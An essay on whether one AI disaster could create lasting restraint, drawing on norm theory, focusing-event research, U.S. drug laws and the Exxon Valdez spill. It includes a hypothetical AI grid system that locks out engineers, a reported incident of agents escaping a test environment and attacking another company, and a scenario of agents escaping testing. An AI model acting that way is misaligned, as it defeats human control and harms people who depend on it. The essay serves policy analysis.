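# Whether a single AI disaster could create lasting restraint

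## What a disaster, a norm and lasting restraint are

Many people who follow artificial intelligence (AI) expect governments and companies to restrain it only after it has caused a dramatic disaster. They predict both that one such disaster would change what people are willing to do with AI and that the change would last. Restraint here means not building, releasing or using a technology despite being able to.

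In a hypothetical case, several neighboring countries let an AI system balance supply and demand on their electricity grids. One January night the system starts shutting down power stations and locks out the engineers who try to take back control. Five countries lose power for a week. People die in hospitals and unheated homes, and the cause is clear from the logs. Politicians talk about little else for months. Ten years later, operators might have returned to AI control with better software, or they might refuse to use it. Companies might be training far more capable systems, and other people might or might not think worse of them for it.

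*AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prize-winning computer scientist, predicts an AI-powered attack on energy systems by the end of 2027. Hinton calls it a "Chernobyl", after the 1986 reactor explosion in Soviet Ukraine, and thinks it "may be enough to make people really pay attention". But attention falls well short of restraint, and it passes, which is why this report asks about ten years rather than one. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) examined a quarter-century of American records on infectious disease, partly because the effects of events on policy often take a decade or more to show.

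### Norms, taboos, laws and pauses

A norm is a shared expectation about how actors ought to behave, and breaking it draws disapproval or punishment. In *What Isn't a Norm?*, Jurkovich (2019) finds the same three parts in each of the definitions that international relations scholars cite most: an actor, an action, and a sense that the actor ought to take or avoid that action. A community has to share all three. American adults normally drink coffee in the morning, but nobody shames one who doesn't, so the habit is not a norm. Jurkovich calls "Nobody should have to live on the streets" a moral principle rather than a norm, because it has moral force but doesn't assign the duty to anyone in particular.

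If every government signed a statement a week after the blackout that AI must be safe, they would have agreed on a principle at most, because the statement doesn't specify who must act. "Companies ought not to sell a grid system that engineers cannot switch off" is a better candidate for a norm, since people could point to the company that broke it. It would still be only a candidate. *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore, 2017) points out that announcing a norm does not create one. The United States preached against commercial cyber espionage for some time, but a norm began to form only when China, Britain and other large economies signed on.

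Jurkovich judges whether a norm has formed by what happens to those who do not comply. Praise for good conduct proves little, because people also praise acts that nobody requires, such as giving to charity. So ten years after the blackout, how people reacted to a company that went ahead anyway would be much stronger evidence of a norm than companies' boasts about their caution.

A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider the forbidden act, even when it would benefit them. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) lists some of the marks of a taboo: it concerns danger, people expect awful or unpredictable consequences from a breach, and a bright line separates what is allowed from what is not. Tannenwald also defines the taboo as the belief that the act is forbidden, not the abstention itself. A decade without AI in control rooms might therefore reflect a taboo, or equally high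 insurance premiums.

Laws and voluntary pauses are visible in a way that beliefs are not, so it is tempting to treat them as proof of a norm. A law is a formal rule with the authority of a state behind it; a voluntary pause is a company's own decision to stop some work for a time. Any of these things can exist without the others:

- Software engineers share strong expectations about what counts as good software, and Finnemore notes that such norms have little or no legal standing.
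- A taboo can do without a law too, as with the use of nuclear weapons, which no treaty binding the nuclear powers forbids outright.
- American law prohibits streaming pirated films, but in Jurkovich's college dormitory nobody thought less of a student who did it.
- OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had by late September 2026 paused training for the second time since July, while governments were mostly still debating, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*.

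A pause like OpenAI's can also happen without a norm. It would be evidence of a norm only if people criticized a rival for continuing to train models.

### Focusing events and warning shots

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 and used it rather loosely. Birkland's *After Disaster* defined it more narrowly and applied it to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Under Birkland's definition, the event is also relatively rare, harms or could harm a definable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. Birkland writes of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

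The blackout meets every condition for a focusing event. According to DeLeo and colleagues, COVID-19 does not, because experts had expected a pandemic, and it came on slowly and was not confined to one place. It had killed more than two million people by the time they wrote, so great harm is not enough to make something a focusing event. A gradual loss of jobs to AI could hurt more people than the blackout and never become one.

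Such an event matters because it can open a policy window, a short period in which a large change of policy is politically possible. According to Kingdon, a window opens when a recognized problem, an available solution and a favorable political mood come together. DeLeo and colleagues caution that the window lasts only about as long as the public and the media stay focused on the disaster and the recovery from it. They add that single events tend not to open a window, because experience of a problem has to build up. One AI disaster may therefore not be enough.

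"Warning shot" is the more common term in debates about AI. It usually means an event short of the worst case that reveals a greater danger to come, but definitions vary. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalog of events that shaped policy on other technologies, records a strict definition that covers only global catastrophes. It also records a looser term, "warning sign", for events that need only raise concern about a future global catastrophe. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis, follows the usual sense and applies the term to events that would often do less-than-existential harm.

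People can establish from the record whether an event was sudden, harmful and widely noticed, but whether it was a warning depends on what they infer about the future. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern was referring to the erratic behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, which some people took as an alarm and others as a minor bug.

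So an event can be one without being the other. If investigators had traced the blackout to worn-out transformers, it would have focused attention on grid maintenance and warned nobody about AI. A warning shot, meanwhile, need not do much damage. The 2026 essay *Warning shots* calls the Hugging Face incident a warning shot. In that incident, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another AI company's systems (Millar, 2026, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*).

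### What counts as lasting

A norm is durable if it holds when breaking it would pay, outlives the memory of the event, and survives violations.

In the first year after the blackout, grid operators would give up almost nothing by abstaining from AI control, because the public wouldn't accept it anyway. Abstaining becomes harder later, when a neighboring operator is saving a lot of money with AI. Whether operators continue to abstain then depends partly on their motive. Larkin and Goddard (2025), in *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, contrast restraint that comes from shame and guilt with restraint that comes from fear and self-preservation, and suspect that real decisions lie on a spectrum between them. If operators hold back only out of fear, better safety engineering could quickly end their restraint.

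Restraint outlives the memory of the event when engineers and officials who were children during the blackout behave as their elders did. That usually takes lock-in, meaning laws, agencies and professional habits that keep a change in place after people stop paying attention. Finnemore describes how training courses spread norms among professionals who never took part in the original argument. A surviving law is not enough, though, and Jurkovich gives the example of torture. The United States has ratified the convention against it, but in a 2016 Reuters poll 63 percent of American respondents thought torture "often" or "sometimes" justified, and only 15 percent ruled it out.

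One violation does not end a norm. If other actors condemn and punish the violator, the episode may even show that the norm still holds. The norm is in danger when people come to accept the violation. Finnemore cites the rule against taking territory by force. During the twentieth century states came to withhold recognition from conquests, but Russia's seizure of Crimea then put even that long-settled rule in some doubt. Norms can also erode through argument. Larkin and Goddard stress that people live among many norms, some of them contradictory, and use one to argue against another. A company that wanted to return to the control room would more likely claim that its new system prevents blackouts and saves lives than announce that it no longer cared about blackouts.

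Four outcomes of a disaster are possible, and later cases can be sorted by them.

| Outcome | The grid, ten years after the blackout |
|---|---|
| No lasting change | Operators and AI companies work much as before, whatever politicians promised |
| Safety rules while the technology goes on | Regulators license grid systems and insist on a manual override; AI keeps spreading and improving |
| A limit on the technology itself | Companies do not build, or operators do not use, some class of AI system that they could build or use |
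| Acceleration | Governments and companies develop AI faster, often as protection against another blackout |

School shootings in the United States usually end in the first way. DeLeo and colleagues observe that they take over the political agenda but seldom change policy. This can be the outcome even when a new law passes, since many laws passed after disasters only send more money to existing programs. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 led to safety rules. Congress broke a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which phased in double hulls but let tankers keep sailing. Rules and limits can overlap, however, and AI Impacts notes that the same act banned some tankers from Prince William Sound, where the spill happened. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 contributed to a limit on a technology, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out the chemicals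 responsible.

In a "Sputnik moment", named after the Soviet satellite of 1957, a country sees that a competitor can do something it cannot and speeds up its own work to catch up. An AI disaster could cause acceleration more directly, by creating demand for more AI as protection. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action, which it says requires backlash, meaning hostility to the technology itself rather than demand for more of it. It forecasts that any hostility after a cyberattack on critical infrastructure would most likely turn into demand for AI defenses. The blackout could easily lead to the same demand.

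### Three claims that people run together

The hope that a disaster would bring about restraint could involve any of three claims about cause. A disaster might be sufficient, meaning that it would produce restraint whatever else was true. It might be necessary, meaning that restraint will not come without one. Or it might only contribute, making restraint more likely.

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, comes close to the first claim. *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'* (Sample, 2026) reports his warning that an accident could shatter confidence in AI, as the burning of the *Hindenburg* in 1937 shattered confidence in airships. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the second claim when he told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would jolt world leaders into acting.

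Russell also passes on a remark by the head of an AI company. Two versions of it make different claims, and either could be true without the other. In the NDTV version, the executive considers such a disaster the best case because it "would get governments to regulate", which makes a disaster sufficient for regulation. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, the same executive thinks that governments will not step in until one happens, which makes it necessary.

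Different evidence would also refute each of these claims. A disaster with no restraint after it refutes sufficiency, while a case of restraint without a disaster refutes necessity, at least as a general rule. *Warning shots* disputes necessity for AI in particular, because job losses might create the political will, or people might come to understand the danger. The claim about contribution is the most modest and the hardest to check, because it requires a judgment about what would have happened otherwise. American rules on medical experiments show the difficulty. In 1964 the public learned that researchers had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent, and hearings, lawsuits and some new hospital committees followed. The public learned in 1971 that researchers had deliberately infected children with hepatitis, and in 1972 that doctors had left Black men untreated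 for syphilis. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974. AI Impacts lists the act as a result of both later scandals, but we can't tell from that sequence whether either would have been enough alone.

### Restraint in use and restraint in development

Restraint can also apply to either the use of a technology or its development. Restraint in use means that the technology's owners refrain from using it, as nuclear powers do with arsenals that they maintain and prepare to fire. Restraint in development means that nobody builds the technology.

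After the blackout, a ban on AI in control rooms would be restraint in use. Even if the ban were strict, popular and durable, it would not stop any company from training a more powerful model. It would satisfy someone worried about the grid, but it would do little for people who fear superintelligence (AI more capable than any human), because they want a halt to progress in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

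There are three competing views of what would happen after an AI disaster. The first is that a single disaster can create lasting restraint. The second is that the reaction fades or turns into a demand for more AI. The third is that a disaster leads to lasting restraint only where people had prepared for restraint beforehand. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes the third view on superintelligence, arguing that if humanity did use a disaster to stop the race, it would probably be because people had already begun to worry.

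## The case that a disaster can produce lasting restraint

The hopeful view starts from how hard it is to regulate a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Officials have to impose costs on particular companies now to prevent a harm that may never come, and the companies can call the harm imaginary.

After a disaster, people can see victims, so they no longer have to trust an expert's forecast to believe in the danger. Those who dismissed the danger lose credibility, including the lobbyists who held up legislation. Politicians who keep blocking a law risk being blamed for the next disaster, so opposition collapses for a few months. That is long enough to pass the law and to create or strengthen an agency, after which restraint no longer depends on people being afraid.

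The strongest form of the argument is that fear fades, but it only has to last until the president signs the bill. American drug regulation is probably the best evidence for this, because the same sequence happened there twice.

### The elixir of 1937

In 1937 an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 prohibited adulterated products and false labels, but the government could act only once a product was on sale.

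Sulfanilamide, one of the first drugs to work against bacterial infections, came as tablets or powder. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid version, and its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting industrial solvent. The company tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and smell but not for toxicity, and in September 1937 it began shipping 240 gallons of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" around the country. Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys, and of the 353 patients investigators later traced, 105 died, including 34 children and some people who had only had a sore throat.

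The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all its field staff to track down bottles, and recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. It had legal grounds to seize the product because the label was false: "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no such grounds. The company's owner denied "any responsibility on our part" and paid a fine of about $26,000 for the mislabeling.

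President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938, nine months after the first shipments. The act required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. A company could start selling the drug if the agency did not object within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180. The act also allowed factory inspections and brought cosmetics and medical devices under federal control.

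### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

In September 1960 another American company, William S. Merrell, applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that the German firm Grünenthal had launched in 1957. Doctors abroad also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA only a month before, was assigned the application and thought the safety evidence was poor. Under the 1938 act, Merrell could start selling the drug if the FDA didn't respond by a deadline, so Kelsey kept telling the company that its application was incomplete, which reset the deadline each time. She still hadn't approved it in November 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and Grünenthal withdrew it.

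Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, and roughly 40 percent of them died around the time of birth. West Germany had several thousand cases, while the United States, with about three times as many people, had 17. The American cases occurred partly because Merrell had given the drug to more than 1,200 doctors for supposed trials. Those doctors gave it to some 20,000 patients, often without telling them it was experimental.

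Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, and had a reform bill before the Senate. In June 1962 other senators and administration officials cut it back at a meeting without his knowledge. On July 15 the *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on its front page. Within three weeks President Kennedy asked for a stronger bill. The Senate passed one by 78 votes to 0 on August 23, and Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on October 10.

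Besides showing that a drug was safe, companies now had to show in well-controlled studies that it worked. They also had to report side effects after it went on sale. Researchers generally had to get consent from the people they tested drugs on. Companies could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had not objected to it.

| Law | What a company had to do before selling a new drug | What the government had to do to keep the drug off the market |
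|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Nothing | Find a false label or adulteration after sales had begun |
| 1938 | Submit evidence of safety | Object before the deadline |
| 1962 | Submit evidence of safety and effectiveness | Nothing: the drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it |

### How the change locked in

The right-hand column of the table largely explains why these laws lasted. Before 1938, keeping a dangerous drug away from patients took effort and depended partly on whether its label happened to give grounds for removing it. Since 1962, unapproved drugs have stayed off the market by default, so the protection has continued without Congress having to become alarmed again.

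The FDA's staff also have reasons of their own to stay cautious. Journalists can find the victims if a reviewer approves a drug that kills people, but patients who die waiting for a delayed drug that would have saved them mostly never hear of it. The agency therefore went on behaving as though the disaster were recent. It even had outside experts review the drugs it had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962 with evidence only of safety. By 1984 it had judged more than 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective.

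Once drug companies had built departments to run clinical trials, they also benefited from a rule that shut out competitors with untested products. Medical schools taught the controlled trial as the way to test whether a treatment works. Other governments set up similar systems, with Britain creating a committee to vet new drugs in 1963 and the European Economic Community requiring authorization from 1965, so an American company that escaped the rule at home would still have faced similar ones abroad. Congress is also built to obstruct change, and the committees and procedures that had delayed reform for years then impeded repeal.

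Remembering the disaster would not have been enough to produce lasting restraint. Chemists have known since 1937 that diethylene glycol is poisonous, yet medicines contaminated with it killed dozens of children in Haiti in the 1990s and in the Gambia in 2022.

The American rules have also held when there was something to gain from breaking them. The number of new drugs reaching the market each year fell by more than half after 1962. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the amendments and argued that they had harmed patients more than they helped, though critics replied that the fall had begun before 1962. In October 1988 more than a thousand AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to treatments. The agency responded by approving some drugs on earlier and weaker signs of benefit, but companies still bore the burden of proof. In 1998 it approved thalidomide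 itself, for a complication of leprosy, with strict precautions against use in pregnancy.

Violations have not undone the rules requiring safety data either. Merrell falsified animal data to win approval for MER/29, a cholesterol drug that gave some patients cataracts. The company withdrew the drug in 1962 and pleaded no contest to criminal charges.

So the drug laws pass all three tests of durability. It is less clear whether a *norm* also lasted. Most people would be outraged by a company that sold a new heart drug without testing it, which is good evidence of a norm. But Congress decided in 1994 that makers of dietary supplements generally don't have to prove their products safe or effective before selling them, and millions of people buy supplements without thinking worse of the makers. People seem to expect testing roughly where the law requires it.

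The restraint is also limited to safety rules. Companies hold back each new drug until regulators approve it, but the industry as a whole has grown enormously. The equivalent for AI would be a regulator that had to approve each frontier model before its release.

### Whether the disasters made the difference

One objection is that reform was coming anyway and the disasters affected only its timing. In June 1933, more than four years before the elixir, Senator Royal Copeland had introduced a bill to replace the 1906 act, and Kefauver's hearings began well before the public heard of thalidomide.

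The record for 1938 is fairly strong evidence against the objection. Copeland's bill had passed the Senate in 1935 and again in early 1937 without becoming law, largely because Congress could not agree on which agency should police advertising. More importantly, the earlier versions did not require companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Legislators added that requirement because of the elixir, and it turned out to be the part that mattered most, since without it Kelsey would have had no application to refuse.

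The objection is stronger for 1962. Kefauver had wanted to require proof of effectiveness before thalidomide became a scandal, and the requirement does not fit the disaster very well. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe, and the law already covered safety. The outcry seems to have rescued a bill that legislators were weakening, and they used it to pass measures that had already been proposed. Even with a vote of 78 to 0, reformers did not get everything they wanted. Congress left out Kefauver's proposal to lower prices by limiting drug patents.

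Americans had seen plenty of visible harm from unregulated products before 1937, but it had not been enough to pass Copeland's bill. Eben Byers, a wealthy industrialist, died in 1932 after drinking large amounts of radium water. An eyelash dye called Lash Lure blinded women, and the FDA put the photographs in an exhibition that reporters called the Chamber of Horrors. The elixir was different because it killed many people within weeks, including children whose parents had followed a doctor's instructions, and because the deaths had a single cause that nobody could dispute.

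All this leaves room for the claim that a disaster of the right kind can get a stalled law passed and make it stricter than its sponsors had asked for, but it rules out the claim that any disaster is sufficient. The third view concerns how far such an effect depends on reformers having a bill ready for the brief policy window.

### What people in AI expect

Many people in AI assume some version of this argument, though they usually don't cite the drug laws. Some safety campaigners openly hope for a warning shot and quote the maxim that regulation is written in blood.

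According to Noema, the chief executive whose remark Stuart Russell passes on called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case because he was comparing it with a future in which governments never step in and a much bigger, perhaps irreversible, catastrophe follows. Russell argues that the companies cannot stop by themselves. A company that held back its next system until it knew how to control it would lose its investors and go out of business. Even executives who want to stop will therefore do so only if everyone else does, and only governments could make all of them stop.

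Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, once gave a similar reason for waiting. He expected much stronger action might eventually be warranted, but said it would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" and on enough detail about the danger to write sensible rules. A disaster could supply the evidence, but it would supply the detail only if investigators could work out what had gone wrong. Amodei has since called for a slowdown without waiting for a disaster.

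Geoffrey Hinton's forecast is more cautious than the word "Chernobyl" suggests. The interview behind it, Booth (2026), *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, describes only a temporary blackout. Landymore reports that Hinton thinks "we could recover from it" and expects it to make world leaders other than Donald Trump "sit up and take notice". The exception matters because the 1938 and 1962 laws both needed a president's signature.

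AI companies are preparing for the political reaction to a disaster. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have privately been working through what would happen after a catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI replied that it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

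The executives' expectations closely match the argument's middle steps. They expect the public to turn further against AI, against Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and against Trump for being reluctant to regulate. They assume Democrats would move fast to shut AI down. A Democratic aide told Curi that Washington can put party differences aside in a real crisis, as it did over the 2008 financial crash and COVID.

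They are less sure that Congress could do it. Its members are old and know little about AI, and much of the economy now depends on building data centers. And people have already downloaded powerful models, which no law can recall. The FDA could send inspectors to track down 240 gallons of elixir because the bottles were physical objects and Massengill knew where it had sent them. A regulator could not do the same with a model that thousands of people had copied.

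Curi reports that the companies believe regulation has no chance of passing now, and that they are hurrying to educate members of Congress so that they can shape the laws politicians turn to after a disaster. This strategy makes sense if legislators then pass existing proposals, as they largely did in 1962. It also means that the companies expect a law passed after a disaster to matter and to last, or they would not try to shape it. The proposals range from a ban on superintelligence to a required "kill switch" for advanced systems, which has bipartisan support and some backing from industry, although experts doubt that it would work. If the companies succeed, the law that lasts may be one they find acceptable.

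A rule's scope would also matter. In one of Curi's scenarios, a swarm of AI agents escapes from a company's internal testing environment. A rule modeled only on the approval of finished drugs would not prevent this, because the company would not yet have released anything. The 1962 amendments also gave the FDA control over testing drugs on people, so a rule that copied that part too might prevent such an escape.

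### Which disasters would help most, and when

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, is skeptical of warning shots, so his account of the most helpful kind is a useful check on the optimists. Shortly after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, he defined a warning shot as an event that people widely believe AI caused, about as sudden as the September 11, 2001 attacks and at least a tenth as shocking and deadly.

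Bensinger thought the most helpful disaster would be a huge accident, with no terrorists involved, caused by a narrow AI system unrelated to the danger he most fears. It would happen 20 to 40 years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Its main benefit would be that a wider range of serious technical people could respectably talk about frightening outcomes. It might also delay AGI by about five years. In one of his more hopeful scenarios, ten extra years doubled humanity's chance of a good outcome from 10 to 20 percent. A disaster six weeks before AI destroyed the world would be too late to make any difference.

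The best disaster would be one unrelated to the main danger, as the elixir was. Its poisonous solvent, diethylene glycol, had little in common with thalidomide, a sedative that harms embryos. The 1938 act worked against thalidomide because Congress had written a rule for all new drugs instead of just banning the solvent. In the case of the blackout, requiring companies to prove any frontier model safe would be more like the act than banning AI in control rooms, which would be like banning only the solvent.

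The drug laws also support Bensinger on timing. A law can pass in nine months, as the 1938 act did, but the habits that make it hard to undo take much longer to form. By the time Kelsey received Merrell's application, the FDA had had 22 years under the act to hire reviewers and get companies used to submitting evidence. Bensinger already suspected when he wrote that AGI was less than 20 years away, and the executives who spoke to Curi expect a disaster within a year.

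Bensinger did not expect a helpful warning shot. He put the chance of any warning shot at about 12 percent. If one happened in 2023 and AGI were otherwise due in 2050, he gave an 85 percent chance that it would have no major effect, 12 percent that it would make the situation a lot worse, and 3 percent that it would make it a lot better. He called the numbers unstable guesses.

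## The case that the reaction fades or turns into acceleration

Bensinger's 85 percent for "no major effect" was a guess, but political scientists have studied the same question for half a century, and much of what they have found is discouraging. Frightened people demand reform, but it costs more than they expected and takes months or years to write, by which time they are thinking about something else.

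There is also a worse possibility, in which people stay frightened but conclude that they need more of the technology.

### Why attention fades

Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that American public attention to a domestic problem follows an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages, almost always in the same order.

| Stage | What happens | Downs's explanation |
|---|---|---|
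| Pre-problem | Conditions are bad, often worse than they will be later, but only some experts and interest groups worry | The problem has not yet caught the public's attention |
| Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm | The public becomes alarmed and also confident of a quick solution | Dramatic events reveal the problem, and voters press leaders to claim that every problem can be solved without reordering society |
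| Realizing the cost | People learn that a solution would take a lot of money and large sacrifices | Part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit someone, often millions of people |
| Gradual decline of interest | People become discouraged, feel threatened by the subject or get bored | The costs have sunk in, and a newer issue is usually in its own alarmed stage |
| Post-problem | The issue gets little attention, with occasional revivals | Other issues have replaced it, though programs created during the alarm usually remain |

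The third stage matters most in this account. Downs's example is smog, which everyone dislikes but which comes largely from cars people want to keep driving. After the blackout, customers might insist for a month that AI stay out of the control room. By the second winter, they would have seen how much human operators added to their bills.

Downs thought that a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people did not suffer from it, if its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not, or was no longer, exciting. The blackout would fit this description once power was restored. The bereaved would be a small minority, every customer would gain from cheaper electricity, and a working grid would not hold television viewers' interest. AI as a whole fits less well, because new systems and new incidents keep it in the news.

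Attention can also come back. Hulme, in *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?*, lists four surges of media interest in climate change between 1989 and 2021. Several accompanied international summits rather than disasters, so campaigners who miss one chance may get another without another disaster.

News coverage of disasters fades quickly. Pew Research Center tracked American news for three and a half years and found that most disasters were "one week wonders". The Haitian earthquake of January 2010, which killed about a quarter of a million people by one estimate, was an exception and stayed among the top five stories for four weeks. But its share of coverage still fell from a peak of 41 percent to 3 percent by the sixth week.

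Shifts in public opinion after a disaster outlast the news coverage, but not by much. In October 2021, 52 percent of Americans told Gallup that they wanted stricter laws on gun sales. That rose to 66 percent in June 2022, just after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. By October it was 57 percent, so almost two-thirds of the increase had disappeared in four months. Congress passed its first major gun law in almost three decades a month after the shooting, and the sponsors would have had a much weaker case if it had waited until the autumn.

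Voting data cover a longer period. Floods along the Elbe hit eastern Germany in August 2002, a few weeks before a national election, and the government responded with generous aid. The political scientists Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller estimated that the aid raised the governing party's vote in the flooded areas by seven percentage points. About a quarter of the gain survived to the 2005 election and none of it to 2009, so within seven years the effect on voting had disappeared even among people who had lived through the disaster. The study measured gratitude for aid rather than support for restraint, which might fade more slowly or more quickly.

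### What Birkland found

Birkland has probably done the most to test whether disasters change policy. *After Disaster* (1997) measured attention mainly by newspaper reports and testimony at congressional hearings. In the book's model, attention to a problem depends on media coverage, the damage and deaths, how widely the disaster is felt, how many groups speak up about it, and what those groups think of existing policy.

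Birkland (2005) explained in his lecture slides, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, that the model worked better for earthquakes than for hurricanes. Witnesses mostly discussed relief at hearings about a particular earthquake, and the national program for reducing earthquake damage at other earthquake hearings. Hurricane witnesses discussed relief at both kinds of hearing, so nobody used the quiet periods to argue for prevention.

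Newspaper coverage differed in the same way. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) examined *New York Times* stories from January 1990 to October 2002. Only 13 of 376 stories about hurricanes appeared without an actual hurricane to report, while 210 of 345 stories about earthquakes appeared without an actual earthquake. Journalists kept writing about future earthquakes, including the risk to nuclear plants and other hazardous buildings.

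Policy also changed more after earthquakes than after hurricanes. The Long Beach earthquake of 1933 led to California's Field Act, which required safer school buildings. After the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, California restricted building on fault lines, set standards for hospitals and created a Seismic Safety Commission. Birkland found only one hurricane that influenced state policy to a comparable degree, Andrew in 1992. Congress created a national earthquake program in 1977 but did not create one for windstorms until 2004.

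Birkland gives several reasons why earthquakes changed policy more than hurricanes did. A large community of engineers and scientists wanted a national earthquake program and knew how to put lessons into practice. People dreaded earthquakes more because no one could predict them, whereas hurricane warnings let people evacuate and carry on as before. Asking for stronger buildings is also easier than telling people not to live by the sea. Finally, big earthquakes kept striking California. The state's record is weak evidence that *one* disaster is enough, because each earthquake added a few laws to what earlier ones had left.

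Even where Congress accepted the lesson, it rarely funded mitigation, meaning measures that reduce damage in advance. Experts agree that money spent on mitigation saves more than money spent after a disaster, and one study Birkland cites put the benefit at four dollars for every dollar spent. Yet from 1988 to mid-1996 the main federal mitigation program received less than 2 percent as much as general disaster relief, and communities could get the money only after suffering a disaster. Politicians gain more from handing out relief quickly than from preventing damage that voters will never see. Birkland concluded that the laws had not changed how officials behaved.

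An event can get a great deal of attention and still change little. The 1999 shooting at Columbine High School received more media coverage than any school violence before it or in the decade after. *Media framing and policy change after Columbine* (2009) found only a limited effect on public opinion and policy.

Aviation security shows how often the cycle can repeat. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, a presidential commission recommended reforms. Representative James Oberstar, who worked on that commission, later complained that the country had failed to sustain its resolve over the following 12 years, according to MIT's *Featured Lunch Speaker*. The crash of TWA Flight 800 in 1996 revived interest because people at first suspected terrorism. Investigators ruled that out, but *Aviation Security* (1998), a report by Congress's auditing agency, the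 GAO, still found the system's weaknesses serious enough to call for long-term attention, three years before hijackers took over four airliners.

Official inquiries seldom preserve a lesson after the public loses interest, according to Scholars Strategy Network, which publishes summaries of academic research. Officials often write "lessons learned" reports quickly, out of an urge to "do something", and fill them with political rhetoric.

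### The *Exxon Valdez* and the law that outlasted it

On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Americans saw pictures of dying seabirds and otters for weeks, but they did not use less oil as a result. *Exxon Valdez 2014* (2014) describes research by Ashlee Humphreys of Northwestern University and a colleague, who found that national news coverage of this spill and the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill helped calm people's anxieties instead of changing how they used fossil fuels. Environmental activists call the result "oil spill amnesia".

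The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 stayed in force after public attention to the Exxon Valdez spill faded. Congress had argued for well over a decade about who should pay for spills and whether federal law should override stricter state laws. It settled the argument 17 months after the accident. The act raised the amount shipowners had to pay and created a fund, financed by a tax on oil, to cover cleanup when they could not or would not. It also required tanker owners to plan for a worst-case spill and set a timetable for retiring single-hull tankers, with a final deadline of 2015.

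That deadline held, even though it came almost 26 years after the spill, when few voters were thinking about the *Exxon Valdez*. The long timetable probably helped, because shipowners could replace old tankers as they wore out. Those who had paid for double hulls also had no reason to want cheaper single-hulled competitors back. An international agreement in 1992 required double hulls elsewhere too. Congress had also provided for councils of local residents, funded by the oil industry, so that monitoring Alaska's oil terminals and tankers would remain someone's job.

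E&E News' *30 years later, Exxon Valdez's legacy still gushes* reports that by the spill's thirtieth anniversary, only one of the 15 Republicans on the House committee that held the first hearings was still in Congress. A federal advisory committee on the spill was still meeting. Punishment proved less durable than regulation. A jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, but the Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million in 2008.

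The act was much less useful against a different kind of accident, because double hulls don't protect against a leaking well. In April 2010 an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 people and released more than ten times as much oil into the Gulf of Mexico as the *Exxon Valdez* had spilled. In a *Washington Post* story listed by the Society of Environmental Journalists, officials who had investigated the *Exxon Valdez* said that its lessons had gone unheeded. The government paused deepwater drilling for about five months and then let it resume under new safety rules.

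The 1989 spill also led to an informal limit on drilling. A Senate committee had approved oil drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge eight days before the accident, and the bill then stalled. Supporters of drilling kept trying, and Congress opened the refuge in 2017. The restraint lasted nearly three decades, though other opponents and arguments sustained it for most of that time. But it had no supporters comparable to the shipowners, who had their own reasons to keep the rule.

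### When a shock speeds a technology up

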